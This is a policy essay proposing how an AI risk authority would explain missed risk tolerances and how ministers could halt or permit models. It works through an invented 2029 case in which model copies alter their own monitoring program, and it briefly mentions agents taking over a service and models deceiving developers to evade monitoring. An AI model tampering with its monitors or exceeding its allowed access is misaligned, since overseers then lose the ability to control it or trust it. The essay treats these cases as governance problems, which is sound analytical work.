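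The office should also forecast things that happen often enough to check, such as the number of containment failures that developers will report next year. If it predicted two and developers reported nine, readers would have reason to doubt its estimate for catastrophes as well. Accurate forecasts of small failures wouldn't prove that it was right about large ones, but checking the forecasts would expose an office that consistently estimated low.

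## What an AI risk authority would have to explain, to whom and how fast

When a trigger is met, the head of the AI risk authority should write to the responsible minister and publish the letter, as the Governor of the Bank of England does. Hardly anybody disputes the inflation figure, but an AI risk letter would begin with an estimate that many well-informed people think is wrong.

### What the letter should contain

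A drafter could require seven items:

1. what was exceeded, by how much and with what uncertainty
2. the cause
3. whether the fault lay with a developer, the authority's own rules or the tolerance
4. the action taken so far
5. the date by which the risk should be back within the tolerance
6. the benefits that the plan gives up, compared with at least one alternative
7. the evidence that would show the plan is failing

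Suppose the tolerance is again a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. The measurement office's middle estimate is 3 in 10,000, and it is 90% sure that the true figure is between 0.5 and 18 in 10,000. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of multiples), there is an 84% chance that the risk is above the tolerance. The average is 5.4 in 10,000, which is higher than the middle estimate because the high values pull it up.

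The authority should compare the average with the tolerance, because the average already allows for the uncertainty. With the same spread, a middle estimate of 0.8 would look safe, but the average would be 1.4 and a letter would be due. The remit should specify the average, or the authority will be tempted to quote the lower middle estimate.

The finding of fault determines who has to act next. If a developer broke a rule, the authority can penalise it. If every developer complied and the risk still rose too high, the authority's rules were too weak. And if the only rules that could bring the risk down are more burdensome than the country would accept, ministers have to change the tolerance or accept the burden. The authority would have a motive to blame others, so it should quote in its letter any rule it accuses a developer of breaking. If it can't find one to quote, the fault is probably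 in its own rules.

The part of the authority's letter on the action taken can borrow from *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes an independent body to judge AI companies' answers about who controls their systems. An answer would need a named person, a date, a number, and a way to stop the system that someone has used or independently tested. A company whose stop had been neither used nor independently tested could say so. In its letter, the authority would name the person who can shut the system down and give the date of the last successful test.

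### An invented miss in March 2029

Alder, an invented developer, uses a new model to maintain its own software. On Tuesday 6 March 2029, Alder reports that copies of the model changed the settings of the program that monitors them, and that its staff didn't notice for nine days. Nobody was hurt. On 8 March the measurement office raises its estimate of the annual risk to the figures above, with an average of 5.4 in 10,000.

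| Step | Deadline | Date in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | 24 hours after the trigger | Friday 9 March |
| Full letter | 30 days after the trigger | Friday 6 April |
| Minister's reply | 14 days after the letter | Friday 20 April |
| Hearing | 14 days after the reply | Wednesday 2 May |
| Next letter, if the risk is still too high | 60 days after the last letter | Tuesday 5 June |

The one-page notice of 9 March gives the new estimate but no cause. In it, the authority announces that it has ordered Alder to stop using the model for this work, which cuts the average to 2 in 10,000. The authority also admits that three other developers monitor their models in the same way and are still running them.

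By 6 April the authority has found that Alder kept every rule. The rules required a monitoring program but allowed developers to run it where the model could alter it, so the authority was at fault. A new rule gives all developers until 30 June to move their monitors to where the model can't alter them, which should bring the average down to 0.8. The letter lists two signs that the plan is failing: a developer reports the same problem after that date, or outside testers disable a relocated monitor.

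The authority could have stopped the other three developers on 9 March and reached 0.8 at once. Over the 113 days to 30 June, this would have cut the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.37 in 10,000. If the lost work had cost £600 million, the cost divided by the reduction in risk would have been about £16 trillion for each catastrophe avoided.

Whether that price is too high depends on what counts as a catastrophe. New York's law on advanced AI, for example, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. £16 trillion would be absurdly high for a disaster of that size, and the authority was right to let the developers carry on. But it would be a low price for a disaster that killed most of the population. Readers can't judge the authority's choice from the probability alone, so its letter should also describe the catastrophe and state the price.

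### Why these intervals

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so a three-day deadline counted from its start would have expired at about the time it ended. Notice within 24 hours is realistic because the measurement office will already have made the estimate, and the authority only has to report it along with its own orders.

The full letter needs more time because early explanations are often wrong. The outside investigators of the attack reported 28 days after their first visit, and some of their early conclusions turned out to be wrong.

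Waiting much longer would be risky. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after shutting down the service that its agents had taken over, so a letter arriving after three months might describe a system no longer in use. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, made a similar point about a proposed federal limit on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate described in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

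The speed of AI development, though, is more a reason to act fast than to explain fast. The authority can give Alder an order on the first day and take a month to work out what happened, as long as nobody requires the explanatory letter before it acts.

Fourteen days gives the minister's officials time to test the letter. The committee then has up to two weeks to read both documents. In this case the hearing takes place 55 days after the trigger, which is slow, so the committee should be free to call the authority sooner. The hearing should go ahead even during a legislative recess. The 60-day interval between letters is a judgement, and 45 or 90 days would also be reasonable. Whatever the interval, the authority should have to write a new letter at once if the estimate doubles.

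### What the authority may keep secret

The authority should never withhold the fact of a miss, the estimate and its range, the finding of fault or the return date. It should be able to withhold a flaw that other developers haven't fixed yet, the names of junior staff and information from intelligence agencies. It should also be able to withhold the methods that caught the model, because a public description could end up in the training data for later models. It should not withhold information just to spare a company embarrassment. If naming the developer would point attackers to an unfixed flaw, the authority could leave out the name until the developer has fixed it.

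The withheld material could go into a classified annex for a committee of legislators with security clearance. The precedent is oversight of intelligence agencies. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of MPs and peers, reads secret material and questions the heads of the agencies, mostly in private. The Prime Minister receives its reports before publication and can remove passages that would harm the agencies' work, but the published version must show that something is missing. Committees of the US House and Senate do similar work. These details and the two episodes below are unconfirmed.

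The British committee sent the Prime Minister a report on Russia in October 2019, but the public didn't see it until July 2020, after a general election. The US Senate's committee wrote more than 6,000 pages on the CIA's treatment of prisoners. It then argued with the executive for months about what to remove from a summary of about 500 pages before publishing it in December 2014. In both cases legislators knew what the report contained but couldn't tell voters until the executive agreed.

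Letting a minister control when an AI risk authority publishes its letter would be a serious weakness in the rules, because the authority may have to tell the public in that letter that the minister set an unrealistic risk tolerance. The minister could delay the letter until after an election.

An annex is still useful. Alder might say in the public letter only that the model "altered its monitoring program", while committee members could read in the annex how it did so and ask why nobody had tested for it. But they can't consult outside experts about what they read, and voters can't judge whether they asked good questions. The annex should therefore supplement the public letter, never replace it. After reading both, the committee should say publicly whether the letter fairly summarizes the full account.

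Someone independent of the authority, the minister and the developers should check each deletion before the letter is published. A retired judge with a technical adviser could do this within the 30 days. The letter should mark each deletion and give the reason for it, and each deleted passage should become public after six months unless the judge renews the restriction.

New York has part of this system. Under the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer that removes information from a published safety document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But the section on redactions doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve them.

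### What existing laws require

Several laws already require or allow reporting on AI risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets a scientific panel of up to 60 experts send alerts to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU AI Act on general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power, to report serious incidents. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces California's reporting rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires yearly audits.

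| Law | Who reports to whom | How fast | What legislators or the public see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Scientific panel to the AI Office | The Office has two weeks to deal with a complete alert | No express duty to publish alerts |
| California SB 53 | Developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | A yearly anonymised report from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | A yearly anonymised report from 2028 |
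| Illinois SB 315 audits | Audited developers to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | Yearly, from 2028 | A summary and a redacted audit report within 30 days |

In California and New York, a developer that finds an imminent danger of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

All of this information goes to officials. None of these laws requires a public body to explain to elected politicians why the overall risk is too high, and none could, since they set no limit on overall risk. An AI risk authority could still use the reports in its estimates.

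The European alert comes closest to expert advice on a missed target. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level". It must give reasons, and more than half of its members must agree. The AI Office can ask for more information, and the two-week period starts only when it receives that information. If the Office decides to do nothing, it closes the alert. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for information, but not when it closes an alert. The Commission appoints the experts for renewable two-year terms.

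Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission meant to rely on these alerts for the year before it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But it didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, ten months into that year (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*), and no alert is known to have followed.

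New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but its definition of an incident is narrow. A stolen or uncontrolled model counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and so does a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" is exempt. If the law had been in force in July 2026, only the part about deception could have covered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether it applied, since the agents were being tested on their hacking skills.

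Developers' incident reports are exempt from public records laws in both states. California's agency can choose whether to pass a report to the legislature. If it doesn't, legislators get only a yearly summary without company names, so they can't tell which developer to question. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027.

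The Illinois audit gives the public more. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as a compliance audit with no equivalent in California or New York. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 included annual audits, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A compliance audit is a weaker test than a risk tolerance, because Alder would have passed the audit. The developer also hires the auditor. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report incidents to both the emergency agency and the Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

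The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Congress may soon limit what states can add to them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would bar new state duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The full text wasn't out ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Drafters in American states should check the final wording before adding any duties proposed here.

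### Proposals for an independent AI regulator

Several writers have proposed regulators with some of a central bank's independence. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, suggests a commission of about five members, insulated from political pressure. He doubts that Congress can still create such a commission, given the Supreme Court's recent rulings. Instead, he suggests that the president publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause, though no court could enforce that promise. He also suggests that a report on AI's dangers be issued within 90 days of the commission's creation. The report would be useful, but it would be issued only once, regardless of whether the risk was too high.

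Others would rely on bodies outside the government. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. An article on Lawfare traces several proposals modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The article's author proposed one in April 2026, and Google and the head of its AI laboratory, Demis Hassabis, followed with their own. In July, *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (Eastland and Cook) reported that the White House was considering such a body, which would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under that plan, an explanation would presumably go to the SEC, and Congress would have to ask for a copy.

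Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, wants to model AI supervision on bank supervision. In *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* ("AI companies need close supervision"), he proposes that government examiners work inside each company and move on after three years. He admits that bank examiners have sometimes spotted a danger but failed to act on it. A published letter would make that failure easier to see.

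*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from the rules that protect the financial system as a whole, and warns that developers would try to raise their measured scores without making their systems safer. An authority's letter should therefore report at least one test that developers couldn't prepare for.

These proposals mostly concern who should regulate AI companies. It is unconfirmed whether any of them includes a numerical limit on risk or specifies what should happen after a miss. A drafter who adopts one will probably have to add a duty to explain misses.

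Budget negotiations can also weaken a regulator's independence. According to the think tank interface, Poland's digital ministry planned a fully independent AI regulator, but the finance ministry objected to the cost, and the compromise gave the digital ministry the job of supporting the regulator. Such a regulator might find it awkward to write that the digital ministry's risk tolerance was at fault.

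### Alarm, attackers and legislators

A public letter would probably frighten some people, as some officials will argue, but some fear is reasonable if the risk is five times the limit. Bank regulators have a better argument for silence, because depositors who hear that a bank is weak may all withdraw their money and make it fail, whereas a dangerous AI model doesn't become more dangerous when people stop using it.

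Silence may not keep the public calm. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of American voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, though some may have been thinking of their electricity bills. A government that says nothing still leaves worried people to rely on leaks and the companies' own accounts. The authority can reduce needless alarm by writing "about 5 chances in 10,000 this year" as well as "five times the limit".

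The danger from attackers is more serious. If Alder's letter had explained exactly how to disable a monitor, somebody could have used the method against the three developers that hadn't fixed theirs. Hughes notes that the Federal Reserve keeps its stress-test scenarios secret so that banks can't rehearse, and an AI authority would need similar secrecy for its tests. This danger justifies withholding technical details for a few months, but it doesn't justify hiding the estimate, which wouldn't help an attacker. Complete secrecy would also hurt the other developers, who need to know that their monitors have the same weakness.

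Legislators could judge only part of the authority's answer. Most couldn't say whether the average risk was 5.4 or 0.5 in 10,000, and the authority's experts could easily confuse them, so an independent office should produce the estimate. But legislators can check whether the authority met the date in its last letter and whether the signs of failure it listed have appeared. Harriett Baldwin did something similar at the Treasury Committee when she asked what had become of Bernanke's recommendations. A technical adviser who had read the annex could help members spot an evasive answer.

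They are also the right people to judge the part of the letter about whether the country should accept more risk for the sake of £600 million of work. That is a political question, and experts have no special claim to answer it.

Deciding which legislators should question the authority may be harder. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker of the US House in January 2027, hadn't ruled out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. A drafter should name the committee in the law, because otherwise rival committees could spend the 14 days before the hearing arguing over which of them should hold it.

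## Designing an emergency override of a national AI risk authority

After an AI risk authority has explained itself and legislators have questioned it, ministers may still believe that one of its decisions is dangerously wrong. They might want to halt something the authority allows, such as the use of a new model, or permit something it forbids. Central bank overrides such as section 19 put the same conditions on an order to raise interest rates as on an order to cut them, which is reasonable when ministers can reverse either order a month later. Nobody can reverse an AI catastrophe, so a drafter should make the power to halt separate from the power to permit.

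### Who would want each power

A minister might want to halt a model because an intelligence agency has learned that foreign spies have broken into the developer's computers, or because the authority seems too ready to believe the developer's assurances. The minister might also want to punish the company for criticising the government. A halt is usually simple to end, because the developer can switch the model back on and has lost only some weeks of revenue. But some of the damage may last, for instance if hospitals relied on the model or a small developer ran out of money.

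Defence ministries would ask for permissions during a war and health ministries during an epidemic, while companies that had paid to train a model would ask at any time. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can cut off access when the permission ends, but nobody can recall a stolen copy or a weapon already designed with the model's help.

### What each kind of mistake costs

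As an illustration, suppose that halting a harmless model for three months costs the country 3 units of lost business, while permitting a model that should have been halted adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost 10,000 units. The expected cost of the mistaken permission, meaning the added probability multiplied by the loss, is 10 units, more than three times the cost of the mistaken halt. The two mistakes would cost the same if the permission added only 3 in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe.

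Ministers can't know beforehand whether they are making a mistake. Suppose the authority warns that a model adds 1 in 1,000, and ministers think there is a 30% chance that the authority is right and a 70% chance that the model is harmless. A permission then has an expected cost of 3 units, which cancels out the 3 units gained by not waiting. They should therefore be more than 70% sure that the authority is wrong before they grant a permission. To order a halt, they need only a 30% chance that the danger is real. (This assumes that somebody uses the three months to remove the danger. If the developer then releases the same model unchanged, the halt has only postponed the risk.)

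Delay can also cost lives or weaken the country's defences:

| What a three-month delay costs | Total | Added risk at which a permission costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| Lost business only | 3 units | 3 in 10,000 |
| Lost business, plus a 1 in 200 chance of a cyberattack costing 1,000 units that the model would have stopped | 8 units | 8 in 10,000 |
| Lost business, plus 9 units of illness in an epidemic that the model would have prevented | 12 units | 12 in 10,000 |

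The ranking reverses once the security or medical harm exceeds 7 units, because delay then does more harm than the 10 units expected from allowing the model. In the epidemic, ministers should allow the model even if they fully accept the authority's estimate.

That conclusion depends on the estimate being roughly right. If half the experts put the added risk at 1 in 10,000 and the other half at 1 in 100, the average is about 50 in 10,000. The expected harm from the permission is then about 50 units, four times the harm from delay in the epidemic. Ministers will find it easier to talk about patients waiting for a drug, but the decision may depend much more on the size of the added risk.

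A permission can also pass this test and still exceed the risk tolerance. If the tolerance is 1 in 10,000 a year, a permission that adds 2 in 10,000 is too risky, even though it costs less than the delay in all three rows. Ministers who repeatedly want such permissions should raise the tolerance openly.

### Ministers and the nuclear regulator in Britain

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects nuclear sites. Section 92 of the Energy Act 2013, in *Part 3 Nuclear Regulation*, gives ministers three powers to direct it. Two of them let ministers direct how the ONR carries out its functions and give it any direction that seems necessary or desirable for national security. Neither lets ministers decide a particular case, such as whether one reactor may restart. The *Energy Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) explain that this is because ministers should not be able to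 overrule an independent regulator's expertise in individual circumstances.

Ministers can use the remaining power in particular cases, but only for nuclear security purposes and in exceptional circumstances relating to national security. The notes give the example of responding to specific information about a threat to a site. A minister presumably couldn't use the power to excuse a reactor from a safety repair because the country was short of electricity. Parliament seems to have given ministers something close to a power to halt activity, but no equivalent power to permit it.

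Ministers must lay every direction before Parliament. If publishing a direction in a particular case would harm national security, they can instead lay a memorandum stating that they gave it and when. But section 92 doesn't require a vote, reasons, a time limit or a record of the regulator's objections. The general power also lets ministers modify the ONR's functions, so a minister might try to draft a general direction that affects only one site in practice.

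Ministers must report each year on how they have used their powers over the ONR. The UK government's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2021) and *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2025), which cover 2020–21 and 2024–25 respectively, list no direction under section 92. Whether ministers gave one in another year is unconfirmed. ONR's *Nuclear Security (Secretary of State Security Directions) Regulations 2018* (2018) also describes a power for ministers to bypass the regulator and give orders directly to the nuclear industry when the industry faces an immediate security threat.

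The British government has recently tried to speed up nuclear approvals, but there is no known case of it directing the ONR. A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that "delay has a cost" (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, 2026). In a policy paper, the government told regulators to treat time as a risk factor and to move on where further safety measures would bring only marginal benefit. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports a plan to give the ONR a secondary duty to support growth, energy and national security. In August 2026 the government moved responsibility for the ONR from the Department for Work and Pensions to the energy department (ONR, 2026).

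These changes are public and apply to every site, which makes favouritism harder than it would be with individual permissions. But nobody has to state how much extra risk the country is accepting. An AI authority could become less cautious in the same way, so its annual report should estimate how much each new duty or piece of ministerial guidance has changed the risk.

### The American committee that can exempt projects

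American law lets a committee allow actions that wildlife experts would forbid. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam because it would have wiped out a small fish, the snail darter. Less than five months later Congress created the Endangered Species Committee, according to Mondaq's *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption* (2026). The committee is nicknamed the "God Squad" because it can let a species die out.

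According to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee*, the committee's seven voting members are six senior federal officials and one representative of the affected states. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, at least five must agree before the committee can exempt a project by the ordinary route. They must find that there is no reasonable alternative, that the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of other courses of action, and that the project matters regionally or nationally. The committee has granted only two exemptions this way, in 1979 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

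In March 2026 it granted another exemption by a different route. The National Marine Fisheries Service had found in 2025 that, without precautions, oil and gas work in the Gulf of Mexico could endanger the survival of Rice's whale, of which about 50 are left. On 13 March the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared that national security required an exemption. Nilsen (2026) reports in *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf* that Hegseth argued environmental lawsuits made drilling uncertain and the country needed the oil during the war with Iran.

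Eighteen days later, the six federal members voted unanimously for the exemption. Their order, in the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), relies on a clause under which the committee "shall grant" an exemption once the Defense Secretary makes such a finding. They concluded that none of the usual tests applied, so the five-vote requirement had no effect. It might have been a weak check anyway, since all six members work for the same president.

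The order keeps the existing precautions for whales, but Earthjustice's *Groups sue over exemption of all Gulf oil and gas activities* (2026) raises the serious objection that Hegseth's emergency was a court ruling that hadn't happened. The exemption is also long for an emergency measure. It covers leases issued up to 2029, which can last about 40 years, so it could still apply in the late 2060s.

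Nearly eight months after the vote, no court is known to have decided whether Hegseth's reasons justified the exemption. In June a judge in Maryland dismissed a challenge to the experts' 2025 analysis because the exemption had made the dispute irrelevant, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision* (2026). In November a district court in Washington dismissed three challenges to the exemption itself, as dpa-AFX's *Court Dismisses More Challenges To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026) reports. The judges held that only the federal courts of appeals could hear them.

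Judges have been tougher on the same administration when it tried to stop something. Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism* reports that federal courts doubted the security reasons for halting offshore wind farms, and that some judges suspected bad faith. A company that has lost millions to a halt has a strong reason to sue at once and can easily show its loss. When the government permits an activity, the people exposed to a small extra risk may not know about it. This difference is a reason to let the AI risk authority itself challenge a permission, and to name the court that must hear the case.

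A drafter should also be wary of a national security exception. Nearly every request for an emergency AI permission will involve national security, so an exception like the American one would almost completely replace the ordinary rules.

### Rules for a halt and a permission

The costs and precedents support fairly simple rules:

| | Halt | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | At once | After the legislature approves it |
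| If legislators don't vote | It lapses after seven days | It never starts |
| Longest term | Three months | Three months |
| Renewal | A new vote | A new vote and a new risk estimate |
| Reasons | Published the same day | Published before the vote |
| The authority's view | Published within two days | Published before the vote |

A halt can take effect before legislators approve it because a mistaken halt does little harm at first. In the example, the country loses 3 units over a 13-week mistaken halt, or about 0.23 a week, so it loses only about 0.23 units if legislators reject the halt on the seventh day. Four mistaken halts in a row would bring the loss to 12 units, more than from the mistaken permission, so renewals need a vote.

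Delaying a permission for a week also loses 0.23 units if the only loss is business. If legislators refuse a mistaken permission, they avoid the 10 units of expected harm and give up 3 units of benefit, a net gain of 7. The vote is therefore worth the delay if it has more than about a 1 in 30 chance of stopping a mistake. If delay also risks a cyberattack, waiting loses about 0.6 units and refusing a mistaken permission gains only 2, so the vote would need about a 3 in 10 chance.

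The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a reasonable case for judging the halt power. It began four days after OpenAI resumed its tests. A minister with this power who knew about the earlier failures could have stopped the tests at once. If he had needed a vote first, the order might easily have come too late. But the power would not have helped a minister who hadn't been told about the failures, so it depends on the reporting duties described earlier.

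The rules offer less protection against a minister with a grudge, who could halt a developer's most profitable model in the week of a product launch. Even a seven-day order might do lasting harm. The British ban on directions in particular cases wouldn't work, because there are so few leading developers that almost any halt concerns one or two of them. The law could instead require the minister to apply the same reasons to every comparable model. It could also entitle a developer to compensation when a court finds that the stated reasons were false.

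The hardest case is a cyberattack that is shutting down hospitals when legislators can't meet for three days. Suppose the authority has forbidden a model that could find and repair the flaw. Permission to use the model could start at once if a small government team runs it on isolated computers and the developer can switch it off. If these limits cut the added risk to 1 in 20,000, the expected harm is only half a unit. A wider release would still have to wait for the vote. The law should allow this exception only if officials can withdraw access, and the authority should confirm that they can before anyone uses the model.

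When ministers request a permission, they should publish figures for the losses a delay would cause and the risk they are adding, and state where they disagree with the authority. If some evidence comes from intelligence agencies, legislators with security clearance can read it in the classified annex. The authority should then publish its own estimate, whether or not it objects. A dissent can't stop a determined government, but it prevents ministers from later claiming that the experts agreed.

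### When a model's weights are public

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. If a developer publishes the weights under a three-month permission, people will still have their copies when the permission ends.

In the example, suppose that the model adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of a catastrophe in every three months of use. If the permission really ends use after three months, the expected loss is 10 units. If the weights are public and nothing else changes, it is about 80 units after two years. It might be lower because defences improve, or higher because people find new uses for the model, and nobody could know which when ministers gave the permission.

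The lapse could still make it illegal for companies to sell access to the model and for cloud providers to run it. Officials can find the expensive hardware that a very large model needs, but the lapse would do much less about a small model or a user abroad. A later halt would have the same weakness.

The emergency power should not allow ministers to publish a model's weights. Supporters of open publication reasonably argue that it lets many more people study a model and use it to repair flaws, and that no single company or government can then take the model away. But these benefits would be much the same a month later, so they should be weighed in an ordinary decision about publication. In an emergency, ministers could usually give the model to vetted hospitals or security teams instead. A government that thinks publication is worth the risk should have to pass a law stating openly that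 the decision is permanent.

Even if the weights are never published, ending a permission may not undo its effects. Thieves can copy weights from a developer's computers, and users keep whatever the model has told them. Legislators should therefore ask what effects would remain after the three months, as well as whether the developer can switch the model off.

### The democratic case for a broad override

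Nobody elects the head of an AI risk authority, yet the authority's decisions could eliminate thousands of jobs or delay a medical treatment. People who believe in democratic control can reasonably say that elected politicians should be able to reverse any of these decisions, for any reason they are willing to defend in public. A list of permitted reasons might also fail to cover an emergency that later occurs.

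The argument for an override is stronger for AI than for central banks, because nobody can check estimates of catastrophic risk against a record of results. The authority's members therefore have a weaker claim to know better than a minister. The authority may also be too cautious if it gets blamed for disasters but gets no credit for useful products.

Elections are a poor check on permissions, though. Voters notice the harm from a mistaken halt almost at once, because companies complain and customers lose a service. If a minister mistakenly permits something that adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, there is a 99.9% chance that the added risk causes no catastrophe and the decision looks sensible. Even after ten such permissions, that chance is about 99%. A minister could therefore take far too much risk throughout a career and never lose an election because of it.

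Legislators face some of the same temptation, so a vote only partly solves the problem. But they have to read the authority's estimate before they decide, and opposition members have a reason to draw attention to it. A good compromise is to let the legislature approve a permission on any ground, while ministers acting alone could only order a halt or use the narrow exception for access that officials can withdraw. A legislature that wanted more protection could require a two-thirds majority for permissions, but a minority could then block one that was needed.

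### Why competition makes permissions tempting

A more capable model is usually more useful to an army or an economy, but it can also do more damage if something goes wrong. Ministers will therefore feel the most pressure to allow a model when the authority has the strongest reasons to forbid it. If a rival country is close behind, a three-month delay may also seem much worse than it did in the example.

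Much of the harm would fall on other countries. Suppose a country would bear a fifth of the 10,000-unit loss. Its expected loss from the permission is then 2 units, against a gain of 3, so a minister who considers only his own voters will grant it. A rival government in the same position will do the same. Each country then expects to lose 4 units from the two permissions and gain 3, so both would have been better off if neither had granted one. The rest of the world bears most of the harm without having had a say.

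The competitive argument for a permission is sometimes right. If the rival is certain to release an equally dangerous model next week, a country's own permission may add little to the total risk, and holding back could leave the country exposed. But the evidence about the rival will usually be secret, and the officials who present it may be the ones who want the permission. Ministers should at least have to show the cleared committee how confident the intelligence agencies are in that evidence, and the expected harm from the permission to the whole world as well as the country.

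American leaders already argue this way. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports Donald Trump's view that a slowdown could help Chinese firms. Clayton has warned that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. These remarks suggest that the government worries more about falling behind than about allowing a dangerous model, though they don't show that the president would allow a model his own experts thought catastrophic.

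### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. monitoring of their models, including safeguards to stop them from hacking other systems
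2. an internal team to check that the monitoring works
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no agreed method of testing. Trump called it "morally binding", but a court can't enforce it. The signatories left open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

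Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Trump told it to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. It has 120 days, until February 2027, to assess the risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do.

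The Force is also reviewing how the government learns about hacks and other incidents. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that by 16 October the Force had told AI companies to report them and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". The Justice Department has since set up its own task force to coordinate prosecutions and work with Clayton's, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

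iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that by early December the companies had promised to create the internal teams and hire the auditors before the end of the year, and that the committees overseeing those teams should meet by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these deadlines, but a company that misses one faces no known legal penalty.

None of this creates an independent authority whose decisions ministers could override. The Force seems closer to the ministers' role, since it answers to the president and one of its aims is to keep the country ahead. According to Cybernews, its charter limits its recommendations on federal responses to existing legal powers. Whether any of those powers would let a president halt a model quickly is unconfirmed. If none does, the president would have to ask the company to stop. A president who wanted a dangerous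 model in use might need no power to permit it, because no federal body is known to have the authority to forbid it.

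## Explanation duties and overrides among treaty parties

Unlike a national AI risk authority, one created by treaty among many governments has no single minister to receive its letter explaining a missed target and no common parliament to hold a hearing. One of the governments judging the miss may also have caused it.

Suppose the parties set a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year for an AI catastrophe anywhere in the world, and the treaty's technical body estimates the risk at 3 in 10,000 and attributes two-thirds of it to developers in one country. The technical body can explain its estimate and admit that its rules were too weak, but it probably can't give those developers orders. Only their own government can, so the treaty should require a letter from each. The technical body would write to every party about the estimate and the rules, and the government would write about what it had allowed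 and what it would change. If developers in five countries had all relied on the same faulty monitoring program, the common rules would be at fault and the technical body's letter would be enough.

The parties' representatives could question the head of the technical body in public, and each national legislature could question its own minister. Both would probably be gentler than a committee of MPs questioning a central banker. Diplomats don't like to embarrass a country whose help they need on trade, and legislators may defend their own country's developers.

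### Three existing duties to explain

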